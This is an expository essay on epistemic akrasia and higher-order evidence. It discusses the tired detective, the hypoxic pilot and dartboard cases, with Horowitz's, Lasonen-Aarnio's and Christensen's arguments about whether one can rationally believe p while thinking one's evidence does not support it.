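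One can also deny that it is always odd to think one's own evidence misleading. In an example from Hawthorne and colleagues, a woman agrees with the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe that people often know what they are going to do by intending to do it, without needing evidence. She intends to go for a run and knows that she will. She also mistakenly believes that her evidence consists only of her experiences, and she thinks that these make it likely that she will stay at home. So she concludes that her evidence is misleading, and this doesn't seem crazy, because she thinks she has another way of knowing. The example shows that this conclusion can be reasonable for someone with an unusual theory of knowledge, but it doesn't make it reasonable for Sam, who has no other way of knowing who took the jewels.

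### Being lucky to have found the thief

Sam might also ask himself how he managed to identify Lucy. He thinks the evidence leads elsewhere, so he can't say it led him to her and has to say he was lucky.

There is nothing wrong with thinking that one was lucky to be right. A man who picks a horse at random and then reads that it won can think this, because the newspaper report now supports his belief. Sam has only the codes, photographs and letters, which he thinks do not support his conclusion. Horowitz adds that Sam can identify the belief he takes to be unsupported, and he keeps it anyway. Most people suspect that some of their beliefs lack good support, but they can't do much about it because they don't know which ones.

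This argument applies to more people than the one about misleading evidence. It requires only that someone think their evidence doesn't support their belief, so it also covers John, who may think that his evidence about his driving is neutral. But it is less powerful. A level-splitter can say that Sam is wrong to think he was lucky, because he read the evidence well, and that his mistake is reasonable because Alex misled him. Anyone who accepts "Lucy did it, but my evidence doesn't support that" will probably also accept "so I was lucky." The argument makes the oddity of akrasia more vivid, but it doesn't give a level-splitter a new reason to reject akrasia.

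Sam could also reason in a worse way. Good evidence usually points to the culprit, and he is confident that Lucy is the culprit, so he could treat her guilt as a sign that his evidence points to her after all and that Alex is wrong about tonight. In a single case, he might avoid this conclusion by attributing his being right to luck, but luck becomes a poor explanation if the same thing keeps happening.

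### Ten nights of thefts

Suppose that Sam works on ten more thefts on ten more nights. Each time he reasons correctly, and each time he has no way of telling that he has. Alex's warning still stands, so he thinks that only about one in ten of his late-night conclusions has the support of his evidence. A level-splitter nevertheless advises him to be 0.9 confident in each name he comes up with. At the end, he can count up what he expects:

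Thieves correctly named: 10 × 0.9 = 9

Names that his evidence supports: 10 × 0.1 = 1

Sam now has to explain how he caught about nine thieves with evidence against only one of them. Suppose a detective who misreads evidence this often has a 0.1 chance of naming the right person on any night. If the nights are independent, his chance of being right on at least nine of the ten is about 1 in 110 million. Sam will probably decide that he can't have been misreading the evidence and that his late-night reasoning is excellent.

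Yet he has never checked any of his answers. No suspect has confessed, and nobody has found any jewels. He counts each answer as correct only because it is the one he reached. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and almost everyone agrees that it is a bad way to find out whether one is reliable.

Sliwa and Horowitz give a version of the story in which Anton works out the doses for a series of patients. According to level-splitters, he may be confident of every dose, so he looks back and thinks he got them all right, although he had expected to be right only 60% of the time. With ten patients, the chance of a perfect record at that rate is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. Anton concludes that the mushrooms never affected him.

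The worry about combining beliefs has some force against this version, but it doesn't help a level-splitter here. If Anton is 0.9 confident in each of ten independent doses, he should be only about 0.35 confident that all ten are right. But Sam's count of thieves doesn't require him to believe that every name is correct. The number he should expect to have right is the sum of his ten credences, which is 9 whether or not the cases are independent.

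She might say instead that bootstrapping is a problem for everyone. Sliwa and Horowitz themselves compare level-splitting with simple reliabilism, which doesn't require a believer to know that her methods are reliable. Reliabilists also have trouble explaining why a person can't use the results of a process to show that the process is reliable. Perhaps a general rule forbids this, and a level-splitter could use it to stop Sam from treating his own conclusions as evidence that he reasons well.

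But Sam is worse off than someone who merely lacks evidence that she is reliable, because he has strong evidence that he isn't. Under the rule, he would also expect nine correct names but only one supported name, and he could not draw the obvious conclusion from the difference. A level-splitter would then need to explain why he may be confident enough in the names to act on them but not to count them. If she drops the rule and lets him count them, he stops being akratic, but he does so by arguing himself out of Alex's warning without learning anything new about the thefts.

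Evidential Calibration avoids the problem because, under it, a person's confidence never exceeds her expected reliability. Anton is 0.6 confident that each dose is right, so he expects six out of ten to be right. He expected the same before he started, so he has no discrepancy to explain.

### Betting on Lucy and arresting her

An akratic detective would also make strange bets. Horowitz observes that Sam should be willing to bet heavily that Lucy is the thief but bet very little that his evidence supports that conclusion. She thinks it irrational to treat the two bets as unrelated.

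Sam is 0.9 confident that Lucy is guilty, so a ticket that pays £100 if she is guilty is worth £90 to him, and he will buy it for £85. He is only 0.1 confident that his evidence supports her guilt, so he will accept £15 in return for promising to pay £100 if it does. The table gives his total winnings or losses from the two bets.

| Is Lucy guilty? | Does his evidence support her guilt? | Sam's result |
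|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | loses £70 |
| Yes | No | wins £30 |
| No | Yes | loses £170 |
| No | No | loses £70 |

Sam makes money only if Lucy is guilty and his evidence does not show it. If he has found the thief by reading his evidence well, he loses £70. In effect, he has bet that good detective work would lead to the wrong person, though nobody has given him any reason to think so.

The bets don't prove Sam inconsistent. A bookmaker can sometimes exploit a person's credences so that she loses whatever happens, but Sam wins in one of the four situations. He considers that situation at least 0.8 likely, so he will see nothing foolish in taking the bets. They reflect the same confidence in misleading evidence that the earlier calculation showed, and are only as objectionable as that confidence.

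Deciding whether to arrest Lucy raises a further difficulty. If Sam is sure that she is guilty, he should recommend a search of her home, but he will have little to say when his superiors ask why. A level-splitter can answer that the police need grounds they can state, and that this rule forbids the search without making Sam's belief irrational. Anton has no such rule to appeal to. Sliwa and Horowitz imagine him dismissing the chef's confession by saying, "But B is right, so who cares if I'm rational? Fetch me that syringe!" Injecting the drug while feeling guilty about his overconfidence would be hardly better. He should ask a colleague to check the dose, but if he is 0.9 confident that it is right, he will see much less need to.

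### Two meanings of "rational"

On the two-standard view, a level-splitter may grant that Horowitz's arguments show Sam to be incoherent, but reply that level-splitting is a claim about evidence, which those arguments do not refute.

This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that akratic beliefs sound odd. It works less well against the argument about misleading evidence, which can be stated without mentioning coherence. If Sam's total evidence makes it 0.9 likely that Lucy is guilty and 0.9 likely that his evidence supports her innocence, it also makes it at least 0.8 likely that his evidence is misleading. A level-splitter must then say that some letters, some photographs and a remark about Sam's tiredness together support this conclusion, and it is hard to see how they could. Lasonen-Aarnio's appeal to bad dispositions would not explain where Sam gets evidence that the clues are deceptive.

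It is easier to see that Sam goes wrong than to explain exactly why. Christensen (2026) argues in *Thoroughly Modest Believing* that akrasia can be rational, but that one cannot defend it by appealing to the believer's own views about accuracy. This challenges philosophers who excuse some akratic people on the grounds that those people see their own beliefs as more accurate than the rational alternatives. It doesn't show that Sam is rational, since he has no good reason to see his belief that way.

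### The suspects' alibis

Hawthorne and colleagues take no side on Sleepy Detective as Horowitz tells it, because they think the answer depends on details she leaves out. In their version, which is more favorable to Sam, there are ten suspects, and he remembers that nine have alibis and that Lucy doesn't. Alex tells him that in about half of the past cases where he knew that only one person lacked an alibi, he reasoned late at night and mixed up who had one and who didn't.

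This remark doesn't seem to count against any particular memory. Similarly, an author can admit that her book probably contains a mistake somewhere without having reason to give up any particular claim in it. If Sam has ten independent memories and there is an even chance that they are all correct, each one has about a 93% chance of being correct. So he can keep relying on them, and they make it likely that Lucy is the thief.

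He may also know each of these ten things without knowing that he knows them. His evidence could then make it likely that he doesn't know all ten, and so that his evidence against Lucy is weak. He would have good evidence both that Lucy did it and that his evidence doesn't support this. Keeping both beliefs looks more reasonable here than in the original case, where Alex challenged Sam's conclusion itself.

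But this depends on what he knows about the number of alibis. Suppose he is certain that exactly one of the ten suspects has no alibi. He remembers Lucy as that suspect, so if he has mixed up anyone's alibi, he must be wrong about hers. Each of the other nine memories is still about 0.94 likely to be correct, but his memory that Lucy has no alibi is only 0.5 likely to be, so he should be much less confident that she is the thief.

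Hawthorne and colleagues could reply that Sam still knows that Lucy has no alibi, since he remembers it correctly, and that this knowledge remains part of his evidence. A conciliatory philosopher will deny that Sam still knows this once he hears that he gets this sort of thing wrong half the time. If Sam leaves open how many suspects lack alibis, his possible mistakes are spread over all ten memories, and the comparison with the author is much better. The alibi version therefore gives level-splitters their best case when Alex's warning applies to many separate memories, whereas in Horowitz's version it applies to the single conclusion that Lucy did it.

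## The pilot short of oxygen: Lasonen-Aarnio's defence of following the evidence

Aisha is flying a small plane with an unpressurised cabin and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She looks at her gauges, dials and maps, and knows that together they support one of two answers, enough fuel or too little, to degree 0.99, but she has to calculate which. She works out that she has enough, and this is what the readings support. Then she checks her altitude and realises that she is at serious risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed. She knows that pilots doing this kind of calculation at this altitude get the right answer only half the time.

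This version of the case, known as Hypoxia, comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Level-splitters advise Aisha to stay confident about her fuel, just as they advise the tired detective to stay confident that Lucy is the thief. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio has defended this sort of advice at length. She argues that no theory satisfactorily explains how news like Aisha's could always defeat a belief, and that we can criticise someone for keeping a belief after such news without calling the belief irrational.

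### Why each answer looks right

It would be reckless for Aisha to fly on over the Pacific, and the obvious explanation is that she should no longer be confident of getting there. If there is an even chance that she has calculated correctly, then it is as likely that her readings make enough fuel 0.01 likely as that they make it 0.99 likely. Averaging the two gives:

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5

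Christensen (2016), in *Disagreement, Drugs, etc*, considers a model on which a person in this position treats her own first opinion like a thermometer reading, to be trusted according to its reliability. In his example, Carmen works out from two trustworthy premises who went to a party, then learns that someone has slipped her a drug that makes people get this sort of reasoning wrong 20% of the time. He thinks her confidence should fall to about 0.8. Confidence can also rise. A forecaster who is 0.6 confident of rain, but learns that wishful thinking often distorts her forecasts, should become more confident of rain if she is planning a picnic. Aisha's first opinion is right only half the time, so it gives her no evidence about her fuel.

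Yet a shortage of oxygen in a pilot's blood uses up no fuel. The gauges show what they showed before, and an engineer on the ground who had the same readings could stay 0.99 confident, even if he knew about Aisha's altitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sharpens the conflict with a version of the case in which the readings don't just make it likely that she has enough fuel but guarantee it:

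1. Aisha's readings entail that she has enough fuel.
2. Learning her altitude takes nothing away from those readings, so her total evidence still entails it.
3. Rationality requires people to believe what their evidence entails.
4. So rationality requires Aisha to believe that she has enough fuel.
5. Because of the altitude, rationality also requires her to suspend judgment.

She can't do both, so anyone who accepts the fifth claim has to explain why the third claim's requirement no longer applies to her, or why she may break it.

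In the original version, the readings leave a 0.01 chance that there is too little fuel, so further information could raise that chance. Perhaps the news about the altitude simply does this, and there is no puzzle. In *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, Lasonen-Aarnio (2013) likes the idea that higher-order evidence is just more evidence, but doubts that it will produce defeat in every case where philosophers want it.

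Many philosophers think people should respond to new evidence by conditionalising, which means adopting the credences they already had on the supposition that the evidence was true. Suppose a woman learns that she has taken a drug that makes people conditionalise incorrectly without noticing. If she still conditionalises correctly on this news, she will have good reason to think she reached her new credences incorrectly. If such a reason always defeats a credence, her new credences are irrational even though she reached them by the right method.

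### The argument against higher-order defeat

Lasonen-Aarnio starts from the common idea that a belief is rational when it comes from following a correct rule. One plausible rule, which she calls Perception, is to believe what your senses seem to show you unless you have reason to think appearances are a poor guide in your situation. This rule works well for trick lighting, because it stops applying to someone who learns that the lighting is deceptive.

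It copes less well with doubts about oneself. Suppose a man sees that it is snowing, and then gets strong but misleading evidence that he has taken a drug that makes him misjudge *how things seem to him*. He has no reason to think that appearances are a poor guide to the weather. Since the story about the drug is false, it really does seem to him that it is snowing. Perception therefore still requires him to believe that it is. Someone who thinks that the story defeats his belief needs a theory with two conditions for rational belief:

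- the belief comes from following correct rules, or at least the correct rules don't prohibit it;
- the person lacks strong evidence that the belief is flawed.

On such a theory, the correct rule for interpreting gauges still requires Aisha to believe that she has enough fuel, but the condition about flaws makes this belief irrational. Defenders of defeat usually say that she can rationally suspend judgment instead. But suspending judgment must also satisfy the condition about correct rules, and the rule about gauges prohibits it. So another correct rule must require it, and Aisha is then subject to two correct rules that she can't both obey. It doesn't help to say that the rule about gauges only *permits* her to believe that she has enough fuel, since she can't be both permitted and forbidden to believe it.

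One could try to avoid the conflict by writing exceptions into the rules. A revised rule, Perception*, might require people to follow Perception unless they have evidence that they are misapplying it or that it is incorrect. But someone could get evidence that they are misapplying Perception*, and would then need Perception**, and so on. Lasonen-Aarnio calls this "a project with no endpoint".

A bolder proposal is to have a single rule that gives the right response for every possible situation. Following Christensen, she calls this an Über-rule. There can be no conflict between correct rules if there is only one. To test the idea, she imagines a person looking at a chart of everything the Über-rule recommends, while an oracle about epistemology announces that its recommendation for this very situation is wrong. If the oracle is trustworthy, the announcement seems to defeat whatever is on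 the chart. Defenders could leave the chart blank for such situations and admit that no response to them is rational. She grants that a rule like this is possible, but thinks it comes at a high price:

- Every familiar rule turns out to be incorrect, even the rule that one may infer q from "p" and "if p, then q", because there are situations in which it would be irrational to follow it.
- Probably nobody could state the Über-rule in a finite and informative way, so it couldn't guide anyone's thinking, and many philosophers want rules of rationality for exactly that purpose.
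- There would be no useful generalisations about how to manage one's beliefs, a view known as particularism.

Ranking the rules looks more promising, since the familiar ones can stay correct. For example, a rule about impaired reasoning might outrank the rule about gauges whenever they conflict, as they do for Aisha. But the ranking is in effect another rule, about which rules to follow, and she could get evidence that it is wrong or that she is misapplying it. If no such evidence could ever defeat the ranking, it is an Über-rule one level up. If the evidence can defeat it, she needs a ranking of rankings, then a ranking of those, without end. A pilot with a finite mind probably could not be guided by an infinite hierarchy.

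Christensen is willing to say that Aisha faces a dilemma, in which both requirements apply and she falls short of full rationality whatever she does. He adds that lowering her confidence is the best she can do. Lasonen-Aarnio asks why it is the best. Neither the rule about gauges nor the rule about impairment settles which is worse to break. A further rule for resolving conflicts would be one more rule that Aisha ought to follow, and it would itself need priority over the rule about gauges. Weighting the rules would settle the matter, but that amounts to ranking them again.

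Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that two assumptions can't both be true: that someone following any rule could get evidence that the resulting belief is flawed, and that rationality would then always require them to revise it. She rejects the second, as does the philosopher Brian Weatherson, who holds the related view that correct standards apply even to people with good reason to doubt them. A correct set of rules can then recommend a belief and also recommend thinking that this belief is irrational. She denies that this advice is contradictory. Even if you ought to *believe* that you shouldn't do something, it doesn't follow that you shouldn't do it. Similarly, the evidence at a trial may require a juror to believe that a man is guilty even if he is innocent.

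### Replies from defenders of defeat

Bradley (2019), in *Are There Indefeasible Epistemic Rules?*, accepts the Über-rule and the particularism that comes with it. He argues that evidence can defeat any ordinary rule, since people might tell you to disregard your own perceptions, or even what other people tell you. Only the Über-rule has no exceptions, and it is unwieldy and may be infinitely long. He also argues that this particularism is more plausible about belief than about morality.

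Whether this answers her depends on whether rules of rationality must be usable or need only settle which beliefs are rational. Some chess moves are best even though no player could list the best move for every position, and players rely on rough maxims instead. The Über-rule could similarly settle which beliefs are rational while people relied on simpler rules of thumb. Lasonen-Aarnio replies to this suggestion that people would still need guidance in following the Über-rule itself. That is a good reply to philosophers who think the rules must be usable, but it has little force against someone who only wants to know which beliefs are rational. Bradley's view seems defensible on those terms.

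Field (2020), in *Anti-Exceptionalism About Requirements of Epistemic Rationality*, raises a different objection to Bradley's view that what rationality requires depends heavily on a person's situation and changes with it. Field argues that evidence about rationality, like evidence about anything else, can sometimes support false beliefs. A person could then acquire good reasons for a false belief about what rationality requires, while the requirements themselves stayed the same.

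Other critics attack earlier steps of the argument. Skipper, in *Higher-Order Defeat Without Epistemic Dilemmas*, favours a theory with one tier instead of two, which builds provisos for higher-order defeat into the conditions for rational belief. If he is right, the rule about gauges no longer requires Aisha to believe anything once she learns her altitude, so the conflict never arises. But he has to show that his provisos cover every case, and the regress of exceptions puts that in doubt. Conee, in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, argues that Lasonen-Aarnio's main argument leaves some theories of higher-order defeat untouched, and that a further argument of hers relies on an unjustifiable assumption.

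Her argument is also aimed at *unlimited* defeat, so someone could accept defeat in Aisha's case without accepting it in every case. Sliwa and Horowitz's Evidential Calibration is short, needs no list of exceptions, and gives Aisha a credence of 0.5. If someone then presented her with misleading arguments against the principle, its defenders could say that it still applied to her. They would be claiming that some rule is immune to defeat, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why the rule about gauges can't be immune instead.

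One possible answer is that a rule for coping with impaired reasoning can help where the rule about gauges can't, because an impaired pilot may not be able to tell what the gauges support. This is a reason to treat the two rules differently, but not a decisive one, since hypoxia could also impair a pilot's estimate of her own reliability. The argument therefore shows that defenders of defeat must stop adding rules at some point and justify stopping there, but not that they must stop before adding one that covers Aisha's case.

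### Can a principle of defeat defeat itself?

Choosing a principle that is immune to defeat looks suspicious when people disagree about that principle. Suppose Nadia, a philosopher, is 0.9 confident that strong evidence of one's own irrationality defeats a belief. She then learns that half of her equally able colleagues have studied the same arguments and reject this principle. Their disagreement is evidence that she has misjudged the arguments, so by her own principle she should become less confident in it.

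Some philosophers find this embarrassing, because they think a true theory of rationality shouldn't undermine people's justification for believing it. It also threatens to create a paradox. Nadia gave up the principle because the principle required her to. Once she no longer accepts it, she seems to have no reason for giving it up, so she accepts it again. But then her colleagues' disagreement counts against it again, and she has to give it up once more.

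The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several responses to this problem. Adam Elga exempts such principles from being undermined. He draws on an argument, going back to David Lewis, that our most basic ways of forming beliefs must recommend themselves. If a method recommended a belief and also recommended switching to a method that forbade it, nobody could follow both recommendations. Bradley thinks it is ad hoc to protect selected rules in this way. Nadia's colleagues are as able on this question as on any other, and it is hard to see why their disagreement should count everywhere except here. Another suggestion is that Nadia should have taken some attitude other than belief towards the principle.

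Christensen denies that Nadia has to enter the circle. She would have to only if rationality required her to follow whichever principles she currently thinks rational, and her principle of defeat doesn't include that requirement. It applies to her whether or not she believes it. So she should lower her confidence in the principle and go on doing what it requires. This is not paradoxical, but she will sometimes have credences whose rationality she doubts, so this answer allows some akrasia to be rational.

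Lasonen-Aarnio doesn't use the self-defeat objection herself. She suspects that it often rests on confusing a recommendation to believe that a rule is flawed with a recommendation to stop following it. Christensen agrees with her on this. But if akrasia is sometimes rational, as his answer allows, he can't tell Aisha to lower her confidence merely because she would otherwise be akratic. He has a different reason, which is that a calculation with an even chance of being wrong is a poor guide to how much fuel she has.

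### Three ways to save the enkratic requirement

In her later paper *Enkrasia or evidentialism?*, Lasonen-Aarnio turns from defeat to akrasia. She presents the conflict between evidentialism, radically misleading evidence and the enkratic requirement as a paradox, and rejects three attempts to keep both evidentialism and the requirement.

The simplest way to try to show that following the evidence never leads to akrasia is to deny that evidence can be radically misleading about what it supports. Lasonen-Aarnio sees no reason why evidence could support falsehoods about everything else but not about this. She also argues that the denial wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a woman knows exactly what her evidence supports, and it doesn't support p. She also has excellent evidence for a mistaken theory of rationality, on which she ought to believe p anyway. If she follows all her evidence, she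 will not believe p but will think that rationality requires her to, so she will be akratic even though she is right about what her evidence supports.

Another proposal, close to Bergmann's view, is that a person loses her support for p by coming to believe that she lacks it. Lasonen-Aarnio asks how the person's new belief could do this. The belief is false, so its content can't become part of her evidence if evidence consists of truths. The fact that she holds the belief may become part of her evidence, but it is unclear why this fact should always outweigh everything else she knows.

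The proposal does even worse with people who suspend judgment. A man who has no opinion about whether it will rain, but believes that his evidence makes rain likely, is also akratic. The proposal could remove his conflict in the same way only if this belief itself made rain likely on his evidence, and nobody can get evidence for rain just by believing that he has some.

The third attempt is the two-standard view. Lasonen-Aarnio finds it surprising that coherence and evidence would conflict here, because other requirements of coherence don't seem to conflict with the evidence. Evidence never supports a contradiction, and if it supports p, and p obviously entails q, then it also supports q. A person who follows her evidence therefore satisfies these requirements too. Worsnip could cite the preface paradox as a precedent for such a conflict, though.

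She also doubts that we can define incoherence as a combination of attitudes that makes no sense to the person who has them. Someone who has accepted a bad theory on which she ought to believe both p and not-p may make perfect sense to herself, but she is clearly incoherent. This objection is fair against a loose definition, but Worsnip's own test is more precise, and he could reply that hardly anyone would calmly keep two beliefs she saw were contradictory.

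### Where the idea of bad dispositions came from

Having rejected these solutions, she gives up the enkratic requirement, so she has to explain why akratic people seem to be doing something wrong. Her explanation develops an idea from an earlier paper, *Unreasonable knowledge* (Lasonen Aarnio 2010). There she describes Suzy, who can see that an object is red. A reliable authority then tells Suzy, wrongly, that a trick lamp is making it look red. Suzy ignores this and goes on believing that the object is red. Most philosophers would say that she no longer knows it.

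The paper defends the opposite answer. Suppose that knowledge is belief that could not easily have been false. Suzy's belief met this condition when she formed it, because the light was normal and her eyesight was good. The authority's mistake changes neither of these facts, so if she keeps the belief on its old basis, it still could not easily have been false. A belief can be safe from error even if it comes from a generally poor method. A barometer that works only in low air pressure is a bad barometer, but someone who uses it only on high mountains can rely on its readings.

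Suzy is still unreasonable, because a good method is not always a good method *to adopt*. One example is the method of believing whatever you see to be the case, even when you have evidence that your senses are deceiving you. Anyone who follows it successfully will believe only truths, since nobody can see that an object is red unless it is red. But a person who adopts this method will also believe what she only *seems* to see, and will ignore true warnings about her senses. She would do better overall to take such warnings seriously.

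Lasonen-Aarnio compares Suzy to a mountaineer who makes the first ascent of a very hard route on Annapurna by carrying no spare gas and turning back dangerously late. With a heavier bag, she might never have managed the hardest part of the climb. She succeeded, but we can still criticise her because she wants to climb many mountains, and taking such risks is a bad way to do that.

### Success and dispositions

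*Enkrasia or evidentialism?* applies the same distinction to rational belief. A belief succeeds if it matches the evidence. It can also show a good or bad disposition, depending on how often the same way of handling one's beliefs would succeed in similar cases. Lasonen-Aarnio gives the example of a lifeguard who has a very realistic illusion of someone drowning and believes the person is in danger, but stays in her chair. Nobody needed saving, so she had no real reason to jump in. But she can't tell such illusions from real drownings, so she can't be disposed to stay in her chair only when her belief is false. Her inaction therefore shows a disposition that would let people drown when the danger is real.

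An akratic person is like this lifeguard. She believes that her evidence doesn't support p, but goes on believing p. If her belief about the evidence is false, as it is when the evidence misleads her about what it supports, ignoring that belief does no harm. But in many other cases such a belief would be true, and the same disposition would lead her to ignore a real reason to stop believing p.

Lasonen-Aarnio thinks this reason is special in two respects. First, it is conclusive, because nothing can outweigh the fact that one's total evidence doesn't support p. New evidence could change what the total supports, but then it would no longer be true that the total doesn't support p. Second, it is conspicuous. Working out what a mass of evidence supports can be hard, but seeing what follows from its not supporting p takes no skill. This explains why akrasia seems worse than an ordinary mistake.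 If two people believe p on the same poor evidence and only one realises that it is poor, that person seems to have an extra fault.

Now suppose that Aisha ignores the warning about her altitude and stays 0.99 confident that she has enough fuel. If her total evidence still supports this credence, she believes exactly what she should according to evidentialism. Her disposition is another matter. Imagine a hundred pilots at this altitude who conclude that they have enough fuel and dismiss the risk of hypoxia. If the gauges favour each answer equally often, about fifty of these pilots have misread them. The number who can expect to run out of fuel is:

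50 × 0.01 + 50 × 0.99 = 50

Aisha is one of the pilots who calculated correctly, but she handled the warning no better than the others. She can't be disposed to dismiss such warnings only when her reasoning is sound, because she would feel just as clear-headed if she were hypoxic. So we can say she should have taken the warning seriously and still accept that her evidence supported her belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to the difference between judging a single act by its results and judging the rule behind it, since following a bad rule sometimes has a good outcome.

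The account doesn't fit Aisha perfectly. She thinks there is only an even chance that her evidence fails to support her confidence, so she doesn't believe that it fails to support it, and she isn't fully akratic. But Lasonen-Aarnio allows that reasons can be more or less conspicuous. A man who knows that a trustworthy newspaper has reported p, and has no reason to doubt the report, is baffling if he believes not-p, even though he isn't akratic. Aisha resembles him, because it is fairly obvious how far to trust a calculation that is as likely to be wrong as right.

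It also matters whether Aisha's evidence still supports a credence of 0.99. Lasonen-Aarnio accepts that higher-order evidence, such as news about one's reasoning, sometimes defeats a belief. A conciliatory philosopher will say that this happens in Aisha's case, and that her total evidence now supports a credence of about 0.5. The dispositional account can't settle this disagreement. It only explains how Aisha can be open to criticism for following her evidence if it still supports 0.99.

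### Objections to the dispositional account

Aisha might not do any better by lowering her confidence, since she would then be responding to a warning that happens to be misleading and failing to respond to her gauges. Lasonen-Aarnio admits this. She thinks some situations are unfortunate and leave people no humanly possible way to match their evidence without showing a bad disposition.

This resembles Christensen's dilemma, but he thinks the conflict is between two demands of rationality that Aisha can't both meet. On the dispositional account, there is one standard of success, matching the evidence, and dispositions are good or bad according to how well they tend to meet it. Lasonen-Aarnio is inclined to say that each way of judging a person comes with its own "ought", so Aisha ought in one sense to stay confident and in another to lower her confidence. That may be true, but she also has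 to decide whether to fly on, and the account doesn't settle which "ought" she should act on.

A different worry is that some akratic people may not have bad dispositions. Al has excellent evidence that he will pass an exam, and believes that he will. A fortune teller tells him that one of his important beliefs is irrational. He concludes that it is his belief about the exam, but he keeps that belief, so he is akratic. Yet his dispositions seem fine, because what he learns from fortune tellers hardly affects his other beliefs or his actions, and he would respond properly to *good* evidence that a belief was irrational.

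Lasonen-Aarnio replies that Al may not believe that his confidence about the exam is irrational. To believe something is, roughly, to treat it like a fact one could reason from, and Al doesn't treat the fortune teller's remark that way. The less his supposed belief affects the rest of his thinking, the less strange his akrasia looks. This seems right about Al, but it doesn't apply to akratic people who take both beliefs seriously. Christensen also doubts that all of these people have bad dispositions.

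## The dart on the board: uncertainty about what one's evidence is

Sam the detective and Aisha the pilot have reason to doubt how well they reasoned. But a person whose reasoning is not in question can also become akratic, because she knows her eyesight is imperfect. Horowitz thinks Sam is irrational but accepts that this other kind of akrasia can be rational. Her example, Dartboard, adapts the philosopher Timothy Williamson's example of an unmarked clock.

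Rosa throws a dart at a large blank board. The dart can stick only at the points of a one-inch grid, where the board is magnetic. Rosa is good at seeing where it has landed, but she may mistake its position for the next point above, below, left or right. She can always rule out every other point, and she knows all this about her eyesight.

The dart lands at (3,3). Rosa should be certain that it is there or at one of the four neighbours, (3,2), (2,3), (4,3) and (3,4), but very unsure which. To keep the numbers simple, suppose she should have a credence of 1/5 in each of the five points. Let "Ring" be the claim that the dart hit one of the four neighbours. Her credence in Ring should then be 4/5.

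If the dart had landed at (3,2) instead, she would have been able to see only that it was at (3,2), (3,3), (2,2), (4,2) or (3,1). Only (3,2) belongs to Ring, so her credence in Ring should have been 1/5. By symmetry, it should also have been 1/5 if the dart had landed at any of the other three neighbours of (3,3).

| Where the dart is | Is Ring true? | Rational credence in Ring | Rosa's credence that the dart is there |
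|---|---|---|---|
| (3,3) | No | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| One of the four neighbours | Yes | 1/5 | 4/5 |

Rosa is therefore 4/5 confident of Ring and also 4/5 confident that the rational credence in Ring is only 1/5. She could say, "The dart probably hit a neighbour, but my evidence probably supports thinking that it didn't." This is the radical kind of akrasia that Sam had, in which a person thinks her evidence supports the opposite of what she believes.

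Rosa can work out where the dart is from the five points she has left open only if she is sure they are the right five. Her eyes always leave open the true position and its neighbours, so if she has left open the right five, the dart is at the middle one. But if the dart were at (3,2), she ought to have left open a different five, and she can't tell whether she is in that situation. She can be sure of her own credences and still be unsure whether they are the rational ones.

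### What Rosa can explain and Sam cannot

Horowitz sees two differences between Rosa and the detective, Sam. One is what they are uncertain about. Sam knows what his evidence is, since the letters and photographs are on his desk, but not what it supports. Rosa may know exactly what each possible body of evidence would support, but she doesn't know which one she has.

Hawthorne and colleagues suspect that this difference comes from using "evidence" in two ways. In a loose sense, Sam's evidence is the clues in front of him and Rosa's is her view of the board, and both of them know what their evidence is. In a stricter sense, evidence is what a person knows. Rosa may then be unsure what her evidence is, because she can know that the dart is within an inch of (3,3) without knowing that she knows it. But Sam may be unsure in the same way, because late at night he may think he knows things he doesn't,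 or discount things he does know. Even if the two kinds of uncertainty could be clearly separated, Hawthorne and colleagues see no reason why one should excuse akrasia and the other should not.

Horowitz's other difference is more important. Evidence is *truth-guiding* about some matter if the claims it strongly supports are usually true and the claims it counts against are usually false. A detective's evidence is normally truth-guiding. Evidence is *falsity-guiding* if it tends to support false claims and count against true ones, as Rosa's does about Ring. Her evidence supports Ring only if the dart is at (3,3), where Ring is false, and it counts against Ring at the neighbours, where Ring is true.

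Rosa should therefore think her evidence about Ring is misleading, and she can explain why without supposing that anyone tampered with the board. If the dart is at a neighbour, most of the points she can't rule out by looking lie outside Ring. Sam has no similar explanation, because Alex warned him only about his reasoning. Horowitz holds that evidence is a guide to truth and that any non-sceptical theory should include this claim. She can still accept that evidence misleads about a few specially chosen claims.

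Over the whole board, though, Rosa's evidence is an excellent guide to Ring. If the dart lands far from (3,3), she will be certain, correctly, that Ring is false. Her evidence would mislead her about Ring at only five positions, however large the board is. It meets the definition of falsity-guiding only if we limit the definition to the positions she has left open, which are those same five. Hawthorne and colleagues question this restriction, because Rosa isn't sure which positions her evidence leaves open.

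### Gappy

They also test Horowitz's boundary with cases in which akrasia seems rational but the evidence is not falsity-guiding, at least in a strict sense. In the first, a pointer can point to any of 100 positions around a circle, and an observer can tell where it is to within three positions either way. It is pointing to 10, so she knows only that it is somewhere from 7 to 13 and should give each of these seven positions a credence of 1/7.

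Let "Gappy" be the claim that the pointer is at 7, 8, 10, 12 or 13. Gappy is true at five of the seven positions she has left open, so her credence in it should be 5/7. If the pointer were at 8, she would have to leave open everything from 5 to 11. Gappy is true at only three of those positions (7, 8 and 10), so the rational credence would be 3/7. The number line below shows the rational credence for every position she has left open.

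| Pointer at | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Gappy true? | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Rational credence in Gappy | 3/7 | 3/7 | 4/7 | 5/7 | 4/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 |

Here a claim is likely if the rational credence in it is above 1/2, and unlikely if it is below 1/2. Gappy is true but unlikely at 7, 8, 12 and 13, so the observer should be 4/7 confident that "Gappy is true but unlikely on my evidence". The pointer is actually at 10, where Gappy is both true and likely. Ring was never both true and likely, because the evidence supported it only where it was false. If falsity-guiding means that the evidence supports a claim exactly where the claim is false, the term does not apply to Gappy.

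Horowitz could reply that this is a technicality. The evidence supports the truth about Gappy only at 10, since at the other six positions Gappy is either true but unlikely or false but likely. If "falsity-guiding" means only that a claim is unlikely in most of the open cases where it is true, Gappy qualifies, because it is unlikely in four of the five such cases.

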